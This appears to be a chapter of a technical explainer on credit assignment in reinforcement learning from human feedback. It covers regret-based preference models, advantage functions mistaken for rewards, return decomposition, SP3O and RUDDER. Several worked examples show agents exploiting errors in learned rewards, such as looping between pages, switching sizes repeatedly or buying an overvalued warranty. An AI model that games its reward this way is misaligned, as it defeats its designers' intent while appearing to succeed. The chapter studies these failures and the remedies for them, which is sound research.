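This version measures the quality of decisions rather than their results. Buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if it wins, whereas partial return favours the winning clip. The definition also helps with the two shoe shops in the previous section, where unanimous answers couldn't show whether the agent should gamble on the perfect pair. Judges who go by regret rate that gamble the same way whether or not the shoes turn up, so their answers show which shop is the better choice. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the best policies, even when the answers are noisy.

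The two models often agree on whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no luck, the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites research in this area to explain why it uses whole episodes with simulated judges, because answers computed from the rewards inside short clips wouldn't resemble human answers.

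### What people went by

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

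The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. Neither model predicts the answers well, though workers could also answer "same", which limits how well any such model can do. A more direct test grouped pairs by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they considered where a route led as well as the reward along the way.

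The choice of model also affected what an agent could learn. With small sets of human answers, rewards fitted with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial return model. With large sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch it produced policies worse than random driving.

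This is good evidence against pure partial return, but the setting made regret easier to judge. The researchers had taught the judges the rules and rewards, and a grid of 100 squares is easy to take in. Judges can only go by regret if they have some idea of what the best policy would do. People watching a robot with dozens of joints, or an agent halfway through repairing a large program, are unlikely to know that.

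Marklund and Van Roy show how a person's mistaken belief can corrupt the learned reward. Suppose a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers the clip in which the robot goes left. An agent that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes the person has the same model, has to assign value to the left edge itself to explain that preference.

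Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip and V(s_k), the reward the judge expects afterwards, correctly or not. The learner fits r and V separately and trains the agent on r alone. The false belief about the grid goes into V, so r still rewards only treasure. They prove that this separation works if the judge's choices between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine. The method also recovers a suitable reward if people judge clips by partial return.

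This solution makes credit assignment harder. In chess, a person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but the recovered reward should depend only on winning. Such a reward is safer, but it provides no more information about individual moves than the result of the game does. The judge's foresight, which had provided information about single steps, is now in V rather than in the reward.

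### An advantage function in the role of a reward

Most systems still use the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a system learns if people actually judge clips by regret. The system fits a function of single steps whose sum over a clip predicts people's answers. Since a clip's regret is minus the sum of its optimal advantages, the function that fits is the optimal advantage, which the system then uses as the agent's reward.

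If the fit is exact, this mistake does no harm. The best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the agent does best by always taking a best action. (The previous section reached the same reward through potential shaping.)

Using fitted advantages as rewards can speed up learning, because each step's reward already shows whether the step was a mistake. In 100 random grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward. This may help explain a surprising result in the 2017 robot experiments, where agents trained on 1,400 computed answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to high reward. However, their computed answers were based on partial return, so the advantage explanation can't fully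 account for the result.

When the fit is inexact, the best action in some states no longer has a value of 0. Suppose that people mildly dislike wasted time, so that going back from the results page to the search page has a true advantage of −0.1, while searching has an advantage of 0. A round trip should then total −0.1. If the fitted function is too high by 0.1 at every step, an error that comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal, searching earns 0.1 and going back earns 0, so the round trip gains 0.1. The agent can always earn more by making another round trip before it buys, so without a step limit it never buys anything.

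The opposite error makes the agent rush to end the episode. If the fitted function is too low by 1 at every step, giving up immediately earns about −3, including the 2 forfeited, while buying the right product in four steps earns about −4.

Knox and colleagues measured this effect in tiny grid worlds. They compared agents trained on the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. Adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest advantage, so the errors above don't affect the second kind of agent. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers had predicted that the difference would depend on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total, and on whether the task called for finishing. The prediction was right in 73 of those runs, and in the other two both agents were close to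 optimal.

They fix this by letting clips run past the end of the episode. After the purchase, the shopping agent enters a finished state in which nothing happens and every step has a reward of 0. In one three-step clip, the agent buys the right product and then stays in the finished state for two steps. In another, it searches, opens the right product and picks a size. Neither clip contains a mistake, so someone who judges by regret has no preference between them. If the fitted function is too high by 0.1 on each step before the finished state, the first clip adds up to 0.1 and the second to 0.3. Fitting the function to the judge's indifference pushes this error towards zero.

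In 30 random grid worlds with simulated judges, adding such clips moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, and more comparisons moved it closer still. Without these clips, agents trained on the fitted function did badly. But the values never reached exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing remains common. They also tried subtracting the highest value in each state from all the values in that state, which removed the problem completely in 90 grid worlds. They advise against this subtraction because it could change the best policies if people actually judge by partial return.

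Taking the action with the highest advantage is the simplest solution, and Knox and colleagues argue that chatbot developers had been using it without realising. When people compare two replies from a chatbot, each clip is one step long. Training then maximises the learned reward of each reply separately and ignores the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, since the benefit of a good reply may come three turns later. If the function is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, and picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. Adding up the same scores over a long conversation would bring back the risk of loops.

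### Asking people to judge differently

A designer who knows which judgment the formula assumes can also try to get people to make that judgment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several such attempts, using the delivery game and its variants. In the first, which had about 40 people in each group, participants saw either each route's partial return or its regret while they compared the routes. They weren't told to use the number, but their answers shifted towards whichever measure they were shown, and the learned rewards improved. This can't be done outside a laboratory, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn.

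Training people is more practical. With ten people in each group, teaching them to calculate partial return or regret changed their answers in the intended direction, but only the regret training led to better rewards. People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return formula more closely, yet the agents did worse. The study attributes this to the fact that the formula doesn't determine the constant.

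The training didn't always carry over to a new game, in which people guided a spaceship to Earth. Those trained in partial return still applied it, but those trained in regret answered much like untrained people. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, perhaps because regret is laborious to calculate. Still, people seem to approximate regret without effort. Untrained people's answers fitted it better than the partial return group's answers fitted partial return.

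The simplest change was to the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return, and the second produced a shift towards regret that was not statistically significant. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly increased agreement with regret, which ignores luck, although the question should have drawn attention to where the van ended up, including by luck. Wording evidently matters, but designers can't yet predict its effects very well.

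### Learning from clips without a reward model

The loops above come from errors in a learned reward function, so another option is to do without one. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) updates the policy directly from comparisons of clips. It models the judge as scoring each clip by the discounted sum of its rewards plus an estimate of what the current policy will earn afterwards, much like a bootstrapped return. The judge has to guess how the agent they are watching will continue, which seems easier than knowing what a perfect agent would do.

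In each round, the agent runs several episodes. The software cuts them into clips of L steps and pairs the clips at random. The clips in a pair may start in different situations. Several judges compare each pair, and the log-odds of their answers give an estimate D of the difference between the clips' scores. The update makes every action in the preferred clip more likely and every action in the other clip less likely, in proportion to D. It also caps how much each action's probability can count, so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

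All the steps in a clip still receive equal credit, as they did when the agent learned from whole episodes, but a clip contains fewer steps. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the judges' estimates are accurate and the clips come from the current policy, the expected update points in the same direction as one based on the full return.

Their analysis also shows why clips can be too short as well as too long. If people watch N steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

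$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where ν is the judges' largest possible error about what follows the clip. Longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which increases the first term. Shorter clips make the verdict depend more on the judges' guesses, which increases the second. With γ = 0.99, about 96% of a judge's error remains in the score of a 5-step clip and about 61% in that of a 50-step clip. In an experiment with a simulated running robot, the best clip length grew as the number of steps the judges could watch increased, as the formula predicts.

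On three simulated robots, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that also avoid a reward model but compare whole episodes. The judges saw the same total number of steps for every method except one, which randomly perturbs the policy. In the longest episodes, SP3O with at least one of its three clip lengths beat all the other methods on every robot.

However, no people took part, and the simulated judges had an unrealistic advantage. They estimated what would follow a clip from the rewards that the agent actually went on to collect in that episode, so the experiment avoided the main difficulty with clips. The judges also gave 50 answers for each pair. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, that is 45,000 answers per update and 4.5 million over the 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 per task, because a reward model can reuse old answers throughout training.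 Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest AI judges as one solution.

They also used SP3O to make a language model's writing less toxic, with single sentences as the clips and an automatic toxicity detector as the judge. When the model wrote passages of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did about as well as the best method that compared whole passages. When the limit rose to 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster and the other methods learned more slowly. Toxicity suits this approach unusually well because a reader can usually recognise an insult without seeing the next sentence, whereas a false assumption near the start of a proof may look harmless until much later.

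## Fitting step rewards that add up to the episode score

Some mistakes look harmless in a clip, and their harm becomes clear only once the episode is over. Another approach, called return decomposition, therefore keeps the judgments of whole episodes and looks for step rewards that add up to each episode's score. It is like working out prices from supermarket receipts that list the items but show only the total. You learn very little from one receipt, but you can work out most prices from many receipts for different baskets, except the prices of items that people always buy together.

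### Return decomposition as regression

If R(τ) is the score of episode τ and r̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action a in state s, the fit minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t}\hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyse the case in which there are finitely many possible steps and each has its own free reward. Let D be a table with a row for each episode and a column for each possible step, counting how often the step occurs in the episode, and let V list the scores. The fitted rewards are then

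$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top V$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large rewards. Many sets of rewards may fit the scores equally well, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the formula picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

For comparisons, the usual approach is to apply the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section to sums of step rewards over whole episodes instead of clips. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) does this too.

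An agent can learn from a single verdict of "good" or "bad" per episode. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for this. If the verdicts follow a formula of a known type, the algorithm's average shortfall per episode from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

### What the fit does with the shopping episodes

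Both shopping episodes include the same search, so its reward cancels. That leaves six unknown rewards and one condition, that the three in A add up to 2 more than the three in B. The smallest rewards that meet it are +1/3 for each of A's three steps and −1/3 for each of B's, although only the choice of product mattered. The regression again splits the credit equally because the data can't separate steps that always occur together.

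An episode with some of these steps but not others would help. Suppose the agent in a new episode opens the right product and buys it without picking a size, and people like this episode exactly as much as A. If the model treats the two purchases as the same step, picking a size must be worth 0, and the other five rewards each grow to 2/5 in magnitude.

| Fit | Search | Open right | Pick size (A) | Buy (A) | Open wrong | Pick size (B) | Buy (B) |
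|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| With the extra episode | 0 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | −2/5 | −2/5 | −2/5 |
| Same size and purchase rewards for both products | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

It is harder to separate the reward for opening the right product from the reward for buying it. People would presumably dislike an episode where the agent opens the product and leaves without buying it. But leaving is a new step with its own unknown reward, so either a reward for buying or a penalty for leaving could account for their dislike. This ambiguity is potential shaping again, and adding complete episodes from the same starting page doesn't remove it.

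The last row of the table needs no extra episode. If picking a size and buying each get the same reward whatever the product, both steps cancel and the whole difference is attributed to the choice of product. How a designer describes the steps can therefore matter as much as how many episodes people judge. The error guarantee in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) reflects this, since it depends on how the summed features of the two compared episodes differ.

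### Spreading the score equally

The simplest method skips the regression. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, divide each episode's score equally among its steps, then set each step's reward to its average credit across the episodes that contain it. If shopping episode A scores 2 and B scores 0, each of A's four steps gets a credit of 1/2 and each of B's gets 0. The search occurs in both episodes, so its reward is the average, 1/4. The rewards no longer add up to the scores, because A's total is now 1.75 and B's is 0.25.

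Averaging works when good steps turn up more often in good episodes. In one of Gangwani and colleagues' examples, an agent makes two choices. One of the four combinations scores 3 and the others score 1. If all four are equally common, each choice in the winning combination averages 2 and each alternative averages 1, so the agent learns the right pair. If the winning combination makes up 70% of the data and the others 10% each, its two choices average 2.75. The rewards therefore depend on who collected the data, and Gangwani and colleagues warn that these rewards can be misleading if the agent gets stuck in one part of the task. A shopping agent that happened to read reviews only in its good episodes would receive a high reward for reading reviews.

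Their full method also rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, so no step gets a negative reward. This again encourages an agent to prolong its episodes, at least until the resulting bad episodes lower the averages.

The method nevertheless did very well on simulated walking robots. The experimenters withheld the usual reward at each step and gave the total at the end of the episode. TD3, a standard learning algorithm, scored 235 with the one-legged Hopper when it learned from that final reward, and 2,981 when the total was spread equally over the steps. With Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, equal spreading raised the score from −123 to 6,844. On a harder task, in which a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, it raised a related algorithm's score from 104 to 160, while random movement scored 90. Giving each step an immediate reward, even a crude average, evidently removes much of the difficulty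 of learning from a delayed one.

### Adding up a random sample of steps

Regression can in principle do better than averaging, but it takes a lot of computation when episodes are long, because the reward network has to run on every step to compute the loss for a single episode. The robot episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and an episode of the Atari game Pong can exceed 20,000.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, estimate the sum from a sample instead. For an episode of T steps, the software picks K steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the result by T/K. On average this gives the correct sum. The squared error, however, also includes the random variation of the estimate, so the expected loss becomes

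$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathcal{L} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[T^2 \cdot \text{Var}_t\big[\hat r(s_t, a_t)\big] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

where the variance is taken over the steps of one episode. The extra term penalises uneven rewards.

In episode A, the choice rewards 0, 2, 0, 0 add up to the correct score of 2. Estimating that score from one sampled step gives 8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, with an average squared error of 12. Estimating it from two sampled steps gives 4 or 0, with an error of 4. Rewards of 1/2 at every step would give 2 every time, with no error. Sampling therefore biases the fit towards equal credit, even when an uneven division is the right one.

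The sample size K controls this bias. At K = T, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary return decomposition. At K = 1, if all episodes are equally long, the best fit gives every step an equal share of the episode score. Ren and colleagues mostly used 64 steps out of 1,000, which makes the penalty's weight about 1.5% of what it is at K = 1.

They argue that some penalty is useful, because there are far fewer episode scores than steps and many poor divisions fit the scores perfectly. Their experiments on simulated robots support this, since a version that subtracted the penalty did worse on most tasks. Over 30 runs per task, their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than equal spreading and than RUDDER, which rewards each step with the change in a predicted score. Larger samples usually helped, but increasing them beyond 64 steps made a clear difference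 only for Half-Cheetah, which has the longest episodes on average. In Atari, the method did best in three of four games. Equal spreading did best in RoadRunner, perhaps because it doesn't need a reward network that can interpret images.

These tests suit the method unusually well because the final score was a sum of step rewards, the software computed it without error, and every new episode came with a score. The robots had to run forwards, and the learned rewards closely tracked how far the robot moved at each step. That is a good sign, but this kind of progress is fairly even over an episode, so a bias towards even rewards does little harm.

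### Scores from real conversations

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, tried return decomposition on human scores. They used 1,656 recorded video conversations, averaging 31 minutes, and the ratings participants gave afterward of how positive they had felt. They wanted to divide each rating among the turns of the conversation and then train a chatbot on the turn rewards.

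Randomized return decomposition reproduced the ratings best, with a mean squared error of 172, compared with 245 for predicting the average rating for every conversation, 286 for RUDDER and 394 for equal spreading. But it gave almost the same reward to every turn. The average reward differed by only 0.007 between turns after which the listener's face showed positive emotion and other turns.

When Lee and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 on these rewards, raters judged it worse than the original model on all eight measures. The share of replies for which raters would want to use the chatbot again fell from 28% to 11%. Lee and colleagues then added a second term to the loss, which pulled each turn's reward towards the listener's facial reaction. The error hardly changed, at 177, but the difference between the two kinds of turn rose to 0.063, and the share of replies for which raters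 would want to use the chatbot again rose to 42%. Training on facial reactions alone did not achieve this. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per method, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the two reward functions fit the scores almost equally well, but the first made the chatbot worse than the original, while the second made it better because it also used information about single turns.

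Newer methods get that information from language models. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a pretrained model to divide the score for a whole dialogue among its turns. It also describes LaRe, in which a language model helps produce step rewards that add up to the episode score. Zhang notes that LaRe was built for tasks such as grid worlds and simple games, though the idea could apply wherever a language model can interpret the actions.

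### When a step's worth depends on earlier steps

All these methods give a step the same reward whatever happened before it, unless the state records the history. Suppose a treasure is worth 1 if the agent has already picked up a key and 0 otherwise, and the state shows only the agent's position. The agent visits neither place in the first episode, only the key in the second, only the treasure in the third, and the key and then the treasure in the fourth. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting rewards are 1/3 for the key and 1/3 for the treasure, which predict 2/3 for the fourth episode and 1/3 for each of the second and third. Adding more copies of the same four episodes wouldn't improve the fit.

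Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state h that carries information from one step to the next:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The learner fits the reward function r, the update rule δ and the starting value of h together, using only the episode scores. In the example, h can record whether the agent has the key. The problem matches multiple-instance learning, in which the learner has to infer labels for items from labels for whole bags of items. Here the episode is the bag and its steps are the items.

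Their best model uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. The model computes each reward from the memory and a direct description of the current step, so the memory only has to hold the history. The agent also receives the memory during training, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether to head for the key or the treasure.

Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks with computed scores. In four, an agent moved around a small map where a treasure zone either moved or changed value depending on the time, a key or a battery charge. In the fifth, a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the best model came closest overall to agents that had the true rewards and hidden state, and outperformed those agents on two tasks, including the spacecraft task. The researchers also swapped some scores between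 episodes to imitate unreliable judges. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the best model did as badly as a model without memory did on clean data.

The key task also shows that a model can predict episode scores well but step rewards poorly. One LSTM learned only to predict the episode score, and the researchers derived step rewards from it afterwards. Its squared error on the scores was 0.36, against 7.76 for the model without memory, but its error on the step rewards was 0.010, hardly better than the other model's 0.011. The model with the direct description of each step had a slightly higher score error, 0.39, but its step-reward error was only 0.001.

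For the spacecraft, half of the training runs went so badly that Early and colleagues left them out of the reported errors. The true rewards were never negative, but the poor models predicted many negative rewards, along with positive rewards that were too large, and these errors offset each other in the sum.

The hidden state can also represent something in the judge's mind, such as a changing mood or a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment and its end. Modelling such a bias should make the fitted rewards match people's scores better. Whether an agent should then act on the bias is less clear, since it might learn to finish impressively instead of doing well throughout. Early and colleagues leave that question open, and they didn't test their method on human scores. (The Preference Transformer, which robotics researchers have trained on human comparisons, also lets a step's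 reward depend on its history.)

### What adding up guarantees

If the fit is exact, the step rewards in each training episode add up to its score. Too much reward on one step is then offset by too little on other steps in the same episode, and an agent that could only repeat one of these episodes would choose the one with the highest score. If the rewards added up to the score for every possible episode, they would be return-preserving, and the best policies would stay the best no matter how the rewards were distributed within an episode.

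Two ways of dividing an episode's score among its steps are certain to favour the same policy only if the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards. Ren and colleagues fitted undiscounted sums but trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value. The choice of division can therefore change which policy is best.

The fit does not guarantee correct sums in new episodes, so it can create loops like the one through the search page. In the first fit of the shopping example, picking a size earns 1/3. If the model gives that reward to every choice of size, an agent with a limit of 50 steps can search, open the right product and switch between sizes for the remaining 48 steps. Its total would be about 16.3, compared with 1 for episode A.

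More realistic errors can come from coincidences in the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* distinguishes features that the true reward ignores from features that affect it but that the model can't observe. Coincidences do the most harm when a step appears in few episodes. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) turns comparisons into episode scores and spreads each score equally over the episode's steps. It reports that one alternative gave extreme rewards to situations that occurred only in very good or very bad episodes, even if they occurred for just one step.

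For the table-based regression, Efroni and colleagues' results show which new episodes are safe. Let d count how often each step occurs in a new episode. If true scores are sums of step rewards plus random noise, then with high probability the error in its predicted score is at most

$$\ell\,\sqrt{d^\top (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} d}$$

where ℓ depends on the number of possible steps and the episode length, and grows very slowly with the number of episodes. The square root is small when d resembles a mixture of episodes that the data contain many times over. For 48 changes of size in a row, it is large.

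Efroni and colleagues use this quantity to decide what the agent should try next. Their first algorithm adds it to each policy's predicted score as a bonus, so the agent favors policies whose predictions could be badly wrong. Finding the policy with the highest total is computationally intractable in general, so they also give a practical version that draws a plausible set of rewards at random and follows the best policy for it. Both algorithms need a score for every episode they try, which is easy to get from a simulator but takes a person's time when the score comes from human judgment.

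## Paying each step the change in predicted score

When the shopping agent opens the wrong product, an observer can tell well before the purchase that the customer will probably be disappointed. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) turns such predictions into step rewards. It trains a network to predict the final score after every step, and sets each step's reward to the change in the prediction.

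Here are plausible predictions for the two shopping episodes, with the rewards that follow from them:

| | Start | Search | Open a product | Pick a size | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, episode A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Step reward, episode A | | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Predicted score, episode B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Step reward, episode B | | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

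The first prediction is 1.0 because the agent opens the right product about half the time. Opening it raises the prediction to 1.9 rather than 2 because the agent occasionally leaves without buying. In episode B, the prediction falls to 0.1 rather than 0 because the agent occasionally goes back. Picking a size doesn't change the prediction in either episode, so the agent no longer loses credit for choosing the correct size in a bad episode, as it did when every step got equal credit.

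Each episode's rewards add up to its last prediction minus its first, which gives 1 for A and −1 for B, still a difference of 2. To make the totals equal the actual scores, RUDDER treats the prediction before the first step as 0, which adds 1.0 to the reward for the search in both episodes. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the prediction is the probability of success, and the reward for each later step is the change it makes in that probability.

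The predictor is an LSTM, so its prediction can depend on the whole episode so far. In the earlier key-and-treasure example, reaching the treasure can raise the prediction if the agent has the key and leave it unchanged if it doesn't.

### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the original task pays the whole score G at the end of the episode, and let R_{t+1} be the new reward for step t. The redistribution is return-preserving if

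$$\sum_{t} R_{t+1} = G$$

in every episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the original task and the new one then have the same best policies. The argument is short. A policy's expected score is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the episode's probability under that policy times its score. Redistribution changes neither number, so every policy keeps its expected score. This is true however badly the rewards are spread over the steps, as long as the agent maximises their undiscounted sum.

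A second theorem identifies the best way to spread them. Let q^π(s, a) be the action value, the average final score when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any step, the rewards still to come average zero. For return-preserving rewards that depend only on the current and previous steps, they prove that this happens exactly when

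$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t] = q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The ideal reward for a step is the difference between consecutive action values. A perfect prediction already includes everything foreseeable, so it changes later only because of surprises, and the good and bad surprises balance out. For instance, once the agent has opened the right product, it has a 95% chance of gaining another 0.1 and a 5% chance of losing 1.9, which average to zero.

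Optimal redistribution frees the agent from having to look ahead. A third theorem states that the average immediate reward for an action then equals its action value minus an amount that depends only on the state. That amount cancels when the agent compares actions, so it can find their advantages by averaging immediate rewards. In the shop, the advantages are 0.9 for opening the right product and −0.9 for opening the wrong one.

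Two older families of methods learn more slowly from delayed rewards. Monte Carlo methods average the final scores of all episodes that contain an action, so chance events after the action also affect the estimate. Temporal-difference methods update an action's value from the estimated value of the next step, so a late reward changes the values of earlier actions only gradually. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct a temporal-difference estimate can grow exponentially with the delay.

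But the first theorem doesn't fully protect an agent that looks only at immediate rewards. Suppose the network wrongly raises its prediction by 0.3 when the agent reads reviews and lowers it by the same amount at the purchase. The total doesn't change, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to read reviews, but one that looks only at immediate rewards does. RUDDER has variants that also estimate the rewards still to come and correct for them.

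The ideal rewards also depend on the current policy. As the agent gets better at choosing products, the prediction before the choice rises towards 2, so the reward for choosing correctly shrinks. The network therefore has to keep learning alongside the agent.

### The correction at the end

Paying changes in a prediction removes the simplest kind of loop. If going back to the search page returns the prediction to its earlier value, the agent loses whatever it gained on the way. However many times it goes round, its total cannot exceed the highest score that the network predicts for a complete episode. (Discounting weakens this protection. With γ = 0.99, gaining 0.9 and losing it one step later leaves a profit of 0.009. RUDDER sets γ to 1.)

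The network can still be wrong about the complete episode. Suppose it has seen few purchases with an extended warranty and predicts a score of 3 for one that deserves 1. The rewards then add up to 3, against 2 for episode A, and the agent learns to buy warranties. RUDDER prevents this with one more reward after the last step, equal to the actual score minus everything the agent has received so far:

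$$R_{\text{end}} = G - \sum_{t=0}^{T} R_{t+1}$$

For the warranty episode, the correction is 1 − 3 = −2, which brings the total back to 1. Since the rewards again add up to the score in every episode, the first theorem applies. The corrected method amounts to potential shaping with the prediction as the potential. Without the correction, the agent maximises the network's last prediction, and the best policy may be the one whose score the network overestimates most.

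The correction reintroduces some delay because it arrives at the end of the episode. It contains all the randomness that no prediction could remove, such as whether the shop has the shoes in stock. If the network predicts the average score correctly, the correction averages zero and the redistribution remains optimal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use a version that spreads the correction equally over the steps. Both versions require the actual score of every new episode.

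### Explaining away

A network can predict the score perfectly and still not help with credit assignment. The shop's order confirmation names the product, so a network could predict the score from that last page alone. Its prediction would change only at the purchase, and choosing the product would earn no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away, because the later state accounts for the score and the earlier action adds nothing to the prediction. It arises whenever the final state records everything the score depends on.

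To fix this, they feed the network the differences between consecutive steps. In their example, an agent takes a key and later uses it to open a door. A marker in the state shows that the agent has the key, and it stays on for the rest of the episode. In the differences, the marker appears only when the agent takes the key. The network has to store that event in its memory, and its prediction changes at that moment. For the shopping agent, the product's name would show up as a change when the product's page opens, but not on later pages that repeat it.

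The remedy assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so a later one can't reveal an earlier one. This assumption would fail if a confirmation page showed the name again after a payment page without it. As a second safeguard, RUDDER trains the network to predict the score after every step, which favours storing important events early.

Using an LSTM also helps because it carries most of its information from one step to the next. Its consecutive errors therefore tend to be similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network without memory estimates the score from scratch at every step, so its errors can make the prediction jump when nothing important has happened.

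### Three artificial tasks and 52 games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first designed three small tasks, each to expose a weakness in a competing approach. In Grid World, the agent should defuse a bomb before running away, but it gets small immediate rewards for running away at once. This is hard for temporal-difference methods, which have to pass information about the delayed reward back through many steps. In The Choice, only the first action matters, but later random events add a lot of noise to the score, which makes the task hard for Monte Carlo methods.

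RUDDER learned both tasks significantly faster than every competitor at every delay. In one series of runs, it needed an average of about 3,500 episodes when the delay was 10 steps and 3,900 when it was 35. The same increase in delay raised the average from about 10,900 to 50,500 episodes for a Monte Carlo method, and from 66,000 to 383,000 for a temporal-difference method.

The third task, Trace-Back, tests reward shaping. Moving up and then right costs 50 immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 to 1,160 episodes, depending on the variant. The best shaping method needed about 36,000, even though its potential came from the same kind of predictions, and a standard temporal-difference method needed 187,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping can remain slow because it leaves the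 original delayed reward in place. They left out Monte Carlo methods, which solve the task very quickly, because the task tests how information about a late reward is passed back to earlier steps, and Monte Carlo methods don't do this. RUDDER's advantage is therefore that it can handle all three tasks, even though some alternatives also do well on individual ones.

The Atari experiments are a broader test. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games, with three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher average score over the course of training in 32 games and the higher final score in 29. That is a modest advantage overall, but the gains were large in the four games that the researchers had singled out for their delayed rewards:

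| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

In Bowling, the network credited the movements that steered the ball towards the pins, long before the game awarded any points. In Seaquest, it credited surfacing for oxygen. The last three rows show some of the worst losses. The researchers traced the failure in Hero to spurious step rewards and the one in Qbert to overfitting to the first levels. In Double Dunk, explaining away occurred despite the use of differences.

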